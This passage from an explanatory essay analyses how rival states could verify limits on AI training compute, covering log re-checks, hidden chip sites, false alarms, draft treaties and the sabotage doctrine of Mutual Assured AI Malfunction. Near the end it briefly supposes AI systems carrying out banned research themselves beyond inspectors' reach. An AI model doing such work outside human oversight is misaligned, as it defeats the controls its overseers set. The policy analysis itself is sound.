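The checks take little compute. If each segment contains 10^20 FLOP, a joint data centre with 1,000 of these chips could re-run one segment in about four minutes, all 300 in 21 hours, and 3,000 in less than nine days. Both sides would find it harder to agree on who builds the data centre than to pay for it.

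But the 10,000 undeclared chips have no log, so A could confirm every segment B handed over and still miss a run of 10^25 FLOP on those chips. The checks have a 95% chance of discovering that much forbidden work on declared chips and no chance of discovering it on undeclared ones. Checking logs is still worth doing because B must then obtain and hide chips to cheat, which is expensive and risky. But it does little good unless A can also look for hidden sites.

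Even if B is honest, a segment can fail a check because a chip made an error or a file was damaged. If this affects 0.1% of segments, an honest B would fail at least one of 300 checks in 26% of months, so a rule that any mismatch counts as a breach would soon end the agreement. If A waits for two mismatches, the false alarm rate falls to about 4%, but the chance of catching B when it falsifies 1% of segments also falls, from 96% to 84%. A could do better by re-running the segments before and after a mismatch. A random fault should leave those intact, whereas a forbidden run would probably span many segments.

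### Who would decide, and what would follow

A mismatch or a suspicious building still has to lead to a decision. Three works from 2025 cover different parts of this problem.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines whether rival states could check compliance with several kinds of AI agreement without exposing too much of their own information. It gives a fairly hopeful assessment for large data centres, if governments invest in the missing tools before they need them. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* surveys methods for three example policy goals. According to the paper, many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible, but more intrusive access, such as inspectors in data centres, can often replace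 them.

This argument implies that part of the technical problem is political, because A and B could begin with inspectors and add better devices later if they wanted an agreement badly enough. But if B refuses inspectors because they would see too much, only the better devices, which are not yet available, can help. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that such refusals are common.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further by providing a draft text. Scher wrote it with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards AI systems far more capable than people, so it does not independently support his survey's optimistic conclusions. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22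 and 10^24. Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring.

The arithmetic supports the figure of 16 chips, though it looks very low beside data centres with hundreds of thousands. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 18 days to reach 10^22, where monitoring starts. The drawback of such a strict limit is that a large hidden site could pass it quickly. In the table of hidden sites above, 10,000 undeclared chips pass 10^24 in three days. Inspectors would therefore have to find an illegal site before it started work, and the draft lets them inspect suspected sites as well as declared ones.

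| | Oxford Martin report | Scher and Thiergart's survey | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would check | Mainly large-scale development and use of AI | Chips and their use, under three example goals | Chips, training runs and banned research |
| Who decides on a breach | Left to the states that make an agreement | Left to the states that make an agreement | A technical body gathers evidence, and member states judge whether to act |
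| What response follows | Left to those states | Left to those states | Anything from sanctions to sabotage and, at the extreme, military force |

The draft lets governments act on credible evidence, a lower standard than proof. Like the Iran deal's snapback, this stops an accused country from blocking the response, even if it is innocent. A mistaken response would do much more harm under the draft than under the Iran deal, because it could be an attack.

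The invented clause has a much milder response, which is to let A break the limit if B does. That is a sensible remedy if A mainly fears that B will get ahead. The draft is based on the assumption that the system itself is dangerous, whoever builds it. A second country training above the limit would then add to the danger, so the draft keeps A bound and gives it ways to stop B. Governments that disagree about where the danger lies would also disagree about what a violation should lead to, even if they had the same evidence.

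In either arrangement, someone has to decide whether A's limit still applies during an investigation. A would lose almost nothing by keeping its limit while the joint data centre repeated the suspicious segments, which takes a day or so. Searching for a hidden site could take months, and B might finish its run in that time. One reasonable compromise would be to set a different default for each kind of evidence. A would stay bound during a dispute over logs, but if B refused access to a suspected site, A could prepare a large run without starting it.

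### Secrets and better algorithms

Companies would object to handing over logs because the logs contain the models, training data and methods that give a developer its lead, and armies would object because some of the same chips may do military work. The joint data centre is supposed to solve this by releasing only a yes or no answer. Each side then has to trust that the building has no hidden transmitter and that its chips do what they should.

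Choosing those chips would require its own negotiation. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. American officials would be no more willing to trust chips from Huawei. The two sides could run every check on both kinds of chip and compare the results, but only if the two designs round numbers in the same way. Older and simpler chips might be easier to trust, but they would make the checks slower.

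Even a perfect data centre would not solve Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a list of where B keeps its most valuable computers is also a list of targets. Large data centres are hard to hide anyway, so B may lose little by listing them. It would lose more by listing a small military site, and might leave it out even while obeying the limit. If A later found the site, it could not establish what the chips there had done, so the agreement would have to treat any undeclared site as a breach in itself.

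Algorithmic progress weakens a limit on training compute even if both sides comply fully. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 8 × 10^25 today. The estimate is uncertain, and a limit on compute might slow progress by making large experiments impossible, or speed it up by pushing researchers to concentrate on efficiency.

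A and B could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but they would have to agree on by how much. B might have discovered an improvement that A didn't know about, and would have good reason to keep it secret. The limit would then be too high for B's methods, and A could not find this out by counting chips. Lowering the limit also makes hidden sites more dangerous, as the table above shows.

The draft agreement therefore also bans the dangerous research. Research leaves much less evidence than training. A few people can develop a better algorithm with a whiteboard and a modest number of chips, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and knowledge of who works where. Such a ban might hold among well-known scientists, whose sudden silence would attract attention. It would be much weaker against a secret government programme or AI systems that did the research themselves.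 A fixed limit on compute is best seen as a way to gain some years, and how many depends on how fast algorithms improve.

### Sabotage in place of an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals will restrain each other without a treaty. If one state tried to dominate through superintelligence, the others would sabotage the attempt, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to discourage states from trying.

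The threat of attack is also a conditional commitment, triggered by a rival's approach to superintelligence. Each state decides for itself whether the condition has been met, and nothing obliges it to consult anyone before it acts. A false alarm under the invented clause ends a limit on training, whereas a false alarm here means an attack on a nuclear-armed country that may have been doing nothing unusual.

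Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that rivals see too little of each other's progress to know when to strike, and that a strike might not do lasting damage. An AI project can approach a dangerous capability gradually, without a single unmistakable event like a nuclear launch. A state that expected sabotage would also have strong reason to disperse its chips, bury them and leave them undeclared, so the threat discourages the declarations that an agreement would need.

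Hendrycks and his colleagues expect espionage to provide the warning. Spies could probably learn that a project with thousands of staff and enormous data centres existed. It would be harder to learn how close the project was to a threshold, which METR found difficult to determine at Anthropic even with the company's cooperation.
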